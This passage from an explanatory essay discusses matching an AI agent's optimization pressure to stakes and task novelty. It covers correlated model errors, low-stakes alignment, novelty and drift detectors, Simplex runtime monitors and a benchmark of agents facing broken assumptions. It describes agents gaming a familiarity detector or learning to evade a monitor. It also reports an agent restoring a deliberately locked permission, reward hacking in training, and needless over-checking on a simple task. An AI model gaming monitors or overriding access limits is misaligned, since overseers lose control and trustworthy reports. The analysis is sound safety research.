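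| Moon landing | One | Many rehearsals | The crew dies |
| Chess final | One | Thousands of earlier games | A lost game |
| High-frequency trading | Millions | Millions, mostly in normal conditions | A ruined firm or a market crash |
| Recommender system | Billions | Billions of clicks, but little about lasting effects | Usually a poor suggestion |

The crew of Apollo 11 landed on the Moon once, in July 1969, but they and the flight controllers had practised in simulators for months. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. In one simulation, a computer alarm led a controller to call off the landing unnecessarily, so the team worked out which alarms it could safely ignore. Similar alarms went off during the real descent, and the controllers told the crew to continue.

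Rehearsals gave the team many chances to learn, and the flight was important enough to justify a long search. The team could optimize the plan aggressively in simulators, where a crash did no harm, and then stay close to what it had practised. But rehearsals couldn't show every detail of the landing site. When the computer steered towards a field of boulders, Neil Armstrong flew past it by hand.

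A chess final also happens once, but it can support strong optimization during the event for a different reason. As long as the player considers only legal moves, winning is almost exactly what the player wants, so k is close to zero and the clock is the main limit. But a player could also win by getting moves from a hidden computer, so a chess final is a controlled environment only while someone enforces the rules.

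In high-frequency trading, a program may make so many trades that the search cost per trade is close to zero. The best accepted fraction is then about √(2k), which depends only on the hidden harm. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 after deploying faulty software. The firm had handled enormous numbers of trades before, but that record was not evidence about a new fault.

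Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. A program that trades 1,000 times a second makes 600,000 trades in the ten minutes people may need to notice a problem and respond. If each trade can lose $1, it could lose $600,000 before they stop it. An automatic limit on losses justifies more optimization pressure than another million successful trades would.

A recommender system chooses which video or article to show a user next. Suppose the best recommendation is worth one cent to the user, and an ordinary one does a hundredth of a cent of hidden harm on average. Then k is 0.01, and with uniform scores the best accepted fraction is about 14%, whether the system makes a million recommendations or a billion. A billion recommendations a day would be worth about $9.3 million, minus up to about $700,000 of hidden harm.

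The system gets immediate feedback on clicks, but clicks are the proxy, so more click data won't show what the proxy leaves out. Asking people weeks later whether they were glad they had watched something might reveal it. The calculation also assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm from each recommendation. If a hundred videos together change someone's habits in a way that no single video would, the designers need to consider the whole sequence.

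### Whose repetition counts?

When Alice asks Bob to arrange her journey, he makes one choice. If 10,000 people ask copies of the same AI model for similar help, each copy may see only one request, but the developer has in effect chosen one method and used it 10,000 times. If the copies can share what one of them finds, the effort of searching is spread over all 10,000 uses. Any harm from the method also adds up across those uses.

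The copies may provide far fewer than 10,000 independent chances to learn, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a language model bet on the answers to questions with two options. If the errors of N agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the agents are worth about

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

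independent forecasters. The measured correlation was 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters, and no number of copies could be worth much more. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than a single agent.

Mixing two model families raised the value of ten agents to about that of 2.3 independent forecasters. Training models on people's preferences seemed to be a major cause of the correlation, which rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers warn that the questions, which test common misconceptions, may exaggerate the correlation, and they didn't test larger models.

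Using different models helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

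Kim and colleagues also used real résumés to simulate hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) similarly warns that when banks use the same model to approve loans, an applicant who tries several banks may be mistakenly rejected by all of them. It recommends measuring how likely all the decisions are to fail together, as well as how often each fails. In the extreme case, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attributes to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors.

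*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement people would expect from independent models. Some questions are hard for almost everyone, so models may fail together without having copied each other. This affects how researchers should explain the correlation, but the combined harm is the same whether it comes from a shared flaw or from hard questions.

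Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The expected total is $10,000 whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, there will usually be between zero and three losses. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 0.1% chance that every copy causes a loss, for a total of $10 million. In that case, the developer also can't learn from the first loss before the others happen.

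The quantilizer's bound may not cover this case, because a thousand people acting independently would almost never all make the same unusual choice. The developer should treat choosing a method for all the copies as one high-stakes decision. Introducing the method to a few users first gives the developer time to find mistakes before it reaches the rest.

### Low-stakes settings

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. Mistakes are then small enough to correct over time, and people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. The system must also be unable to seize resources or corrupt its own training before people can respond.

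Let D be the most that any one decision can change the total value, L the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to fall short of a well-aligned one by a total of no more than about

D × L × √T.

Because this grows with the square root of T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If D is $1 and L is 100, then, ignoring a constant factor, the limit is $1 per decision after 10,000 decisions, which is no better than no guarantee. It falls to 10 cents after a million decisions and to one cent after 100 million.

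Christiano argues that retraining lets the system adapt when its circumstances change, so the developers don't have to anticipate every difficult situation. They still need a good objective, because retraining on a misleading one would reinforce the mistake. The mathematical guarantee also requires convexity, which neural networks lack, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice.

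Low stakes do not rule out serious harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, things could still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". A recommender system could do harm this way even if no single recommendation mattered.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers might arrange a low-stakes setting for an AI research agent. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which limits how many actions the agent can coordinate. They keep training the agent on its work, using debates between AI systems to help people judge whether its answers are true.

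Buhl and colleagues accept that the agent will make some errors, and pessimistically assume that it chooses them to do as much damage as possible. The setting is safe only if a disaster would require more bad actions than the agent is likely to take. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions between resets and errs on 0.1% of them makes about 10 errors. If the developers reset the data centre every 1,000 actions instead, the expected number falls to one.

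This reasoning fails where even a few errors can do great harm, because the harm may happen before any retraining. Before deploying the agent, the developers would then need evidence that it won't start behaving differently. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind even for the low-stakes setting, partly because developers can't reliably tell whether a model is avoiding certain strategies during training.

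### Stakes or frequency?

Stakes and reversibility explain several cases where frequency gives the wrong answer. A player should think hard in a chess final that happens once, and a trading firm should restrain a program that trades millions of times a day. The formula also supports this explanation when search takes little effort, because c/n is then negligible even for one use and the best accepted fraction depends only on k.

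*When to use quantilization* argues that AI actions can generally have astronomical benefits or harms. On that assumption, an agent with broad freedom to act has a guarantee only if it imitates ordinary behaviour, no matter how often it acts. Quantilizing is worthwhile on a narrower task only if two conditions hold, neither of which involves repetition: a modest improvement on human performance is enough, and the objective and the human examples together include everything important.

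The best argument for frequency is that people often learn the stakes of a task by repeating it. A warehouse operator knows that a bad route wastes only a few minutes because thousands of bad routes have done no worse. When a task is new, people may not yet know what harm the objective leaves out. Frequency is also usually easier to measure than hidden harm, although a tested limit on damage can sometimes replace a long record.

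Christiano's definition of low stakes also depends on repetition, since retraining improves only later decisions. If a system makes one decision and never faces anything similar again, its developers may be able to undo a mistake but can't make up for it by doing better next time. Where search needs experiments or people's time, frequency still determines how much search is worth doing.

When the stakes and frequency of a task call for different amounts of optimization pressure, the stakes should usually take priority. In the uniform model, an agent that only imitates ordinary behaviour forgoes at most half a unit of score per use. An agent that searches too hard can do expected harm of up to k/q per use, which grows as q shrinks unless something in the environment caps it.

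## Estimating at runtime how familiar a task is

An agent can't count how often a task has come up until someone decides which tasks count as the same. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and tries to save as much money as possible. The next invoice could be both the thousandth it has handled and the first from a supplier that has gone bankrupt. The money may then have to go to a court-appointed administrator, and paying the usual account may not settle the debt. The first description suggests searching hard for savings, but the second suggests caution.

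Every case belongs to many groups, and an event can be common in one and rare in another. There is no general rule for choosing which group to use. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*.

### Which tasks count as the same

Grouping tasks too coarsely makes rare tasks look familiar because they are counted with common ones. Suppose the agent has paid 1,000 invoices and made four serious mistakes, all on the ten invoices from suppliers in financial trouble. Its error rate is 0.4% across all invoices but 40% on invoices from those suppliers, and the 40% is based on only ten cases.

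Grouping too finely causes the opposite problem. If the agent groups invoices by supplier, date and exact amount, nearly every invoice is the first of its kind and past experience seems useless. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes this effect in text grouped by wording. Two phrasings of the same idea counted as different kinds, which inflated the estimate of how much remained unseen.

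A more useful approach is to group tasks by the assumptions the agent's method relies on. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) defines novelty as a change that breaks an assumption behind a previously successful run. The invoice agent may assume the supplier is solvent, its bank details are correct and the goods arrived. An unusual amount then matters only if one of these assumptions depends on it. People can list these assumptions in advance, as they do for an operational design domain, but they may miss some.

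### Estimating from counts

Once the groups are fixed, an agent can use its records to estimate how often it will meet something new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n tasks, then

chance that the next task is of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n.

If 40 task types appeared exactly once in 1,000 tasks, the estimated chance that the next task is of a new type is 4%. A past task picked at random has no match among the other 999 only if its type appeared once, which is true of 40 tasks in 1,000. The next task is compared with 1,000 past tasks instead of 999, so its chance of having no match should be almost the same.

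The answer depends heavily on the grouping. The same 1,000 invoices might give:

| Grouping | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| All invoices together | 0 | 0% |
| By supplier | 40 | 4% |
| By supplier and exact amount | 700 | 70% |

The estimate can also be wrong by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

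1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, this is about 16 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 20% under the guarantee. The typical error is much smaller, around one point if about 20 types have appeared exactly twice.

Good–Turing is most useful for choosing a method before the tasks arrive. When an invoice comes in, the agent can look up whether it has seen the supplier before. But if the groups don't account for solvency, a known supplier that went bankrupt yesterday will still look familiar.

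The *rule of three* estimates how often a method might fail when it hasn't failed yet. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After processing 300 invoices without a failure, the agent can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) calculates from the exact formula that this upper bound is 22% after 12 clean runs and 78% after two. If only 12 of the 300 invoices came from abroad, the agent has strong evidence about invoices in general but little about foreign ones. These bounds cover only failures that somebody would have noticed.

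Both methods assume that past and future tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) explains that this is hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieved documents change, tools create feedback loops, and developers update the model. For example, 300 clean runs with last month's model may reveal little about this month's.

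### Detecting drift

A *control chart* is a simple way to detect such changes. Someone chooses a measurement, such as the share of each day's payments that staff have to correct. The monitor records the measurement's mean μ and standard deviation σ while everything is working, then raises an alarm whenever a later measurement falls outside μ ± kσ. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed and k is 3, false alarms occur about once in 370 measurements.

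Because the chart considers each measurement separately, it is slow to detect small but lasting changes. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the chart takes about 44 measurements on average to raise an alarm. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence instead. To watch for increases, it calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − b),

where x_t is the latest measurement and b is an allowance for ordinary variation. It raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. If b is half a standard deviation and the threshold is five, a pair of CUSUMs watching for rises and falls detects the same shift after about 10 measurements, with a false alarm about once in 465.

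Both tools need a period of normal behaviour to compare against. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested control charts on simulated groups of language-model agents that learned from each other. With a fixed baseline, the charts raised alarms when the agents were only learning. A baseline that moved with recent behaviour avoided these false alarms, but it could miss a slow, harmful change because it shifted along with it.

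Someone also has to choose what to measure. A narrow measurement is sensitive to the change people expect but may miss others, whereas a broad one covers more possibilities but reacts slowly. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a monitor that learns what to measure as it goes. At each step, it:

1. uses past observations to guess what has changed, and builds a score that should be higher after that change;
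2. compares the next observation's score with the average for a set of older examples;
3. increases its running total of evidence if the new score is higher and reduces it if the score is lower;
4. raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

With enough older examples, a threshold of 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm. In practice, 30 older examples were enough to control false alarms.

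Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by an AI system. It was generally faster than monitors with a fixed measurement. In the clinical notes, it detected the effects of a known model update. Many of the doctors thought the update had improved the notes, so a correct alarm doesn't necessarily indicate harm.

Drift is harder to detect within one conversation. Şenol gave three older language models 100-turn dialogues that required tracking changing information, such as the stock in several warehouses. When the models saw the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The decline began before the detectors had a normal period to learn from. Signals that could be measured without knowing the right answers were also misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell, its repeated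 answers to the same question became more alike, which can happen when a model reasons consistently from a wrong stock figure.

Even in simulations where the detectors knew which answers were correct, a single dialogue was rarely enough to detect a fall in accuracy. Accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points for them to detect it within 33 turns 80% of the time. Pooling six dialogues reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. Repeating a task therefore helps an agent detect that the task has changed, as well as learn how to do it, but an agent that does a task only once has no other dialogues to pool.

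### Recognizing a single odd task

Drift detectors need many measurements, but an agent may have to recognize one strange invoice as soon as it arrives. A *conformal p-value* compares the invoice with familiar examples. The agent first gives each of n familiar tasks a score for how odd it looks, using a scoring method that nobody tuned on those tasks. It then scores the new task and calculates

p = (1 + number of familiar tasks that look at least as odd)/(n + 1).

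If 9 out of 999 familiar invoices look at least as odd as the new one, p is 1%. The agent flags a task when p is no higher than some limit α. A new task from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among the familiar ones, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that this chance is an average over the sets of familiar examples an agent might have collected, so false alarms could be more common with an unlucky set.

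The guarantee doesn't cover missed alarms. If the oddness score were random, false alarms would still stay within the limit, but the agent would flag novel tasks no more often than familiar ones. The guarantee also weakens when the agent calibrates on one kind of task and works on another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, states that its guarantee is only approximate for unseen tasks, although its scores stayed fairly stable on them.

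The result therefore depends on the oddness score. One common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before producing its answer. The detector calculates the average list for each familiar class, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers normally vary together. The squared distance of a new input x from a class is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

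and the detector uses the nearest class. This measures differences relative to normal variation. If a supplier's invoices typically vary by $10, one that is $50 above average is five units away, but if they vary by $100, it is only half a unit away.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such detectors can fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its own task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on images of dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis detector had an *AUROC* of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random novel input a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

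Detectors that rely on the network's uncertainty about its answer had a similar problem. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A network can be uncertain about a familiar image because it contains two objects, and confident about an unfamiliar image because it resembles familiar ones.

Results for language are also uneven. *AP-OOD* (2026) compared detectors on a small language model, using five kinds of unfamiliar text. The average AUROC was 0.68 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.65 for comparison with the nearest familiar examples, 0.78 for a score based on how improbable the text was under the model, and 0.87 for the paper's own method. On posts from the forum 4chan, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.35, so it usually rated them as more familiar than the familiar text.

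*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance also does badly with few examples when it's used to detect requests that a chatbot hasn't learned to handle. If each request is represented by 768 numbers, the detector has to estimate 295,296 variances and covariances, so it has the same problem as an investor with too many assets and too little data.

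Another approach is to train several models on the same task and flag inputs on which they disagree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) used this in a robot planner that chose actions by their predicted chance of success. A language model sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table, and the planner chose some of them because their predicted chance of success was mistakenly high. Predictions for impossible actions varied about ten times as much across the models as those for familiar actions, so the planner could reject impossible actions by setting a threshold on this variation.

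*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that disagreement between similar models can understate uncertainty, because they tend to make the same mistakes. More experience can also reduce disagreement without making novel inputs easier to recognize. In an experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, a detector based on uncertainty about a model's parameters got worse as the model saw more familiar data, because that uncertainty fell for all inputs.

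### Warnings during a long task

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and an unfamiliar feature may appear only halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of uncertainty could predict failure in five models doing online research and answering expert-level questions. At the end of a run, the model's stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60. One reason is that agents often switched lines of search, so low confidence might refer to an idea they were about to drop.

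The researchers recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its final confidence is low. This is sensible for research, where a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it, but not for payments. Final confidence isn't always informative either. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that stated confidence and the probability the model assigned to its text both predicted failure at close to chance on long tasks in two other domains.

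The reference class problem also affects these evaluations. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's success rate alone has an AUROC of 0.9 across all 20 runs, but does no better than chance within either task.

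Such a predictor reached 0.945 across a whole benchmark, but when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task, early warning systems scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping bad runs early would start to save computation at a score of about 0.84 to 0.93. Present methods are therefore better at predicting which tasks an agent will find hard than at detecting that a particular run is going wrong. This favours setting the optimization pressure before the agent starts and limiting what the agent can do if the prediction is wrong.

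### Turning the estimate into pressure

Suppose the hidden harm, k, is 0.005 on familiar tasks and 0.5 on novel ones. If 4% of tasks are novel and the agent can't tell which, the expected hidden harm is

0.96 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.0248.

When search uses almost no resources, the best accepted fraction is √(2k). This rises from 10% to about 22%, so the agent gives up a little over one bit of optimization pressure. Only one in 25 tasks is novel, but novel tasks account for about 80% of the expected harm.

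| Chance that the task is novel | Expected hidden harm | Best accepted fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 14% |
| 4% | 0.025 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.104 | 46% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 100% |

The 20% row is roughly the worst case that the Good–Turing guarantee allows after 1,000 tasks. The harm on novel tasks is even harder to estimate, because by definition nobody has measured it. If it were 5 instead of 0.5, the best accepted fraction at a 4% chance of novelty would rise to 64%. A reliable limit on damage would reduce this uncertainty without requiring a better novelty detector.

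A detector lets the agent search harder when there is no alarm. Suppose it flags 60% of novel tasks and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, it correctly flags 24 of the 40 novel ones and mistakenly flags 48 familiar ones. A third of the flagged tasks are then novel, compared with 1.7% of the rest. With uniform scores, the guarantees are:

| | Accepted fraction | Guaranteed value per task |
|---|---|---|
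| Ignore novelty | 10% for every task | 0.70 |
| No detector | 22% for every task | 0.78 |
| Imperfect detector | 16% without an alarm, 58% with one | 0.81 |
| Perfect detector | 10% for familiar tasks, 100% for novel ones | 0.86 |

In this example, simply allowing for novelty helps more than adding the imperfect detector.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Mistaking a novel task for a familiar one is ten times as bad here as the reverse. If the agent treats a familiar task as novel and imitates ordinary behaviour, its guaranteed value falls from 0.90 to 0.495, a loss of about 0.4. If it treats a novel task as familiar and chooses from the top 10%, its guaranteed value falls from 0 to −4.05. An agent choosing between these two responses should therefore imitate ordinary behaviour whenever the chance that the task is novel exceeds about 9%.

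This calculation ignores how staff respond to the alarms. Two thirds of the imperfect detector's alarms are false, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can make people stop trusting a system. If staff start approving flagged invoices without reading them, a more sensitive detector may provide less protection. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) recommends checking, after a novelty alert, whether the agent is actually failing. For invoices, this second check might be a search of the public insolvency register, so that staff see only the cases that remain unclear.

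Agents that decide for themselves when to ask can also ask too much or too little. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures the share of an agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, which falls when the agent asks too much, and the share of obstacles that its questions resolve, which falls when it asks too little.

### What the agent should do instead

When a task might be unfamiliar, an agent can use a simpler method. The invoice agent could pay on the usual date by the usual route instead of looking for a discount. This limits optimization pressure, but it is safe only if ordinary behaviour suits the new situation. Imitating how clerks pay solvent suppliers won't help if the supplier is bankrupt. The agent needs to imitate a clerk who has noticed the bankruptcy, and that clerk would probably stop and ask.

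A smaller, reversible step can give the agent time to learn more. For example, it could schedule the payment for tomorrow and cancel it if the supplier's details turn out to be wrong. Doing nothing may also be reversible, but it isn't always safe. A government facing an epidemic may have to act before it understands the disease.

The agent can also hand the decision to a person or a more capable system. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the rule that an agent should pass a task to a stronger model when the expected cost of continuing exceeds the cost of handing over. If a wrong payment would cost $1,000 and a clerk can reliably check an invoice for $10, the agent should ask the clerk when it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 1%. The rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own competence, which may be least accurate on the tasks where it most needs help.

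### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a control engineering design for falling back safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers originally developed it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

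The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe, which doesn't require estimating how familiar the situation is or explaining the main controller's actions. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states from which the backup could do so *recoverable*, and describes a common way to add a margin for movement between checks. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 2 metres to stop, moves at up to 3 metres per second, and has a monitor that checks ten times a second. The robot could travel 0.3 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch to the brakes when an obstacle is 2.3 metres away. Until then, the monitor doesn't limit how hard the main controller optimizes.

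*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the monitor can return control once the system is safe and stable, so a false alarm reduces performance only temporarily. The main controller's freedom still depends on which states the backup can recover from. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) give the main controller more freedom by using several backups and working out during operation which states each can recover from.

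Engineers normally prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The system prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The Simplex architecture can fail in an unfamiliar situation that breaks an assumption behind its safety check. Spilled oil might double the robot's stopping distance to 4 metres, and switching at 2.3 metres would then be too late. The design is also harder to apply to a language-model agent, because there is no equation for what someone will do after reading an email. Designers can still ask whether an action can be undone. A bank can hold a large payment for a day and cancel it on request, but a confidential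 message can't be taken back once someone has read it, so the monitor has to act before the message goes out.

### Who should make the estimate

An agent that optimizes its score has a reason to call a task familiar, because it can then search harder and avoid interruptions. It can do this without intending to deceive. Suppose an agent can describe a bankrupt supplier's invoice in 20 ways, and each has an independent 5% chance of making the detector treat it as familiar. If the agent tries descriptions until one passes, it has a 64% chance of success. The familiarity estimate has then become another proxy objective whose errors the search exploits.

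A separate component could make the estimate, much as the Simplex architecture uses a separate monitor. The component should choose the reference class before the agent proposes a plan, and read the invoice and the supplier's records itself instead of relying on the agent's description. If developers penalize the component only for false alarms during training, it will learn not to raise alarms.

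There is some evidence that a second model can catch mistakes the first one misses. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one language model's answers to another and measured how unlikely the text was according to the second model. On tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics, this measure identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did, which is particularly useful when the first model is confidently wrong.

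A separate component can still be wrong, since it may also overlook the bankruptcy. And if developers repeatedly adjust the agent until it triggers fewer alarms, they may teach it to produce whatever the component fails to detect, even though the agent has no control over the component. Someone needs to check a random sample of the tasks that didn't trigger an alarm to find out whether alarms have become rarer because the agent has improved.

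## How well AI agents judge the task in front of them

An agent that meets an unfamiliar task must be able to notice that something differs from what it expected, work out what the difference invalidates, and then search less hard or stop. An invoice agent might notice that a supplier's letter mentions a court-appointed administrator without realizing that the usual payment account is now wrong. Or it might realize this and still look for a discount. Recent studies of language-model agents mostly measure the first two abilities, and the best evidence on the third comes from accidents.

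### Breaking one assumption at a time

*When Successful Strategies Fail* tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The researchers built a system called AGNI, which turns ordinary tasks into novel ones. AGNI uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every stage:

1. It attempts an ordinary task eight times and keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as that a folder is writable.
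3. It proposes small changes to the computer, each of which would break one of these assumptions.
4. It makes a change and writes a new solution. The old solution must now fail and the new one must work.
5. It attempts the changed task eight times, and keeps it only if some attempt succeeds by dealing with the change and none tries to cheat.

The instructions and the success criterion stay the same, and nobody tells the agent what has changed. In one task, the agent has to count how many lines in some log files contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI saved the logs in a different text encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini questioned the zeros, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts. In another, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 also questioned the zeros, but repeated the search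 and reported them anyway.

The researchers gave seven models five attempts at each task. The three test sets contain 140, 118 and 87 pairs of ordinary and changed tasks.

| Test set | Average, ordinary | Average, changed | GPT-5.5, ordinary | GPT-5.5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

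On the first set, GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 3% to 25.5%. Success on ordinary tasks did not reliably predict which model would cope best with changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini had a higher success rate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the ordinary tasks (94.5% to 89.4%) but a lower one on the changed tasks (61.9% to 74.2%).

These figures show how well agents perform when an assumption breaks, but not how often that happens in practice. AGNI searches for changes that defeat the usual solution. It also discards any change that GPT-5.5 never overcomes in eight attempts, which probably inflates GPT-5.5's results. The seven models include no Claude or GPT-6 model, so the size of the gap for the newest agents is unknown.

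### Seeing the evidence and understanding it

The researchers had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on the first test set. The table compares how far two models got on the changed tasks.

| | Recognized something unexpected | Diagnosed the change | Got past it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much worse at working out what had changed. In 41% of its runs, it repeated an approach that had already failed, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 rarely failed after recognizing a problem, so most of its remaining losses seem to come from runs in which it never said anything was wrong. GPT-5.5 judged its own runs, so the labels for those runs may be somewhat too favorable.

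When the researchers described the exact change in the instructions, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance (range 59.2% to 82.1%). This agrees with the SkillGuard result that knowing the failed assumption made repairs far more successful. But with that description, the models didn't have to diagnose the problem themselves. A statistical detector that reports only that a task looks odd would probably help less, especially for a model like Grok-4.20, which usually notices this already.

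More reasoning effort helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and reduced the gap between ordinary and changed tasks from 44 to 33 percentage points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by trial and error:

| Training | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on changed tasks |
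|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary tasks and changed versions of them | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, and the model states the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| The same, with extra reward for new fixes after a stated diagnosis | 53.9% | 25.1% |

Practice on ordinary tasks made the model more competent but hardly more adaptable. Practice on changed tasks helped much more, although on TB-Lite it raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The extra reward in the last row led to a small case of Goodhart's law. After a failure, the model took an action it called diagnosis or revision 88% of the time, up from 32%, but 41% of its commands failed, up from 17%, and it solved fewer tasks.

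These tests don't measure whether an agent lowers its optimization pressure. An agent succeeds only by finishing the original task, so one that stopped to consult a person would fail. The researchers' example of good adaptation is an agent that finds a folder has become read-only and restores its write permission. That is harmless on a test machine, but in a company somebody may have locked the folder on purpose. Training an agent to get past every obstacle could make it better at diagnosing problems but less likely to stop. The researchers suggest using similar methods to test whether agents respect limits on their access.

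### Recognizing an easy task

Agents can also treat a familiar task as if it were unpredictable. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that has to replace one icon on a website it has edited many times. It spends several minutes rereading the project before changing two lines.

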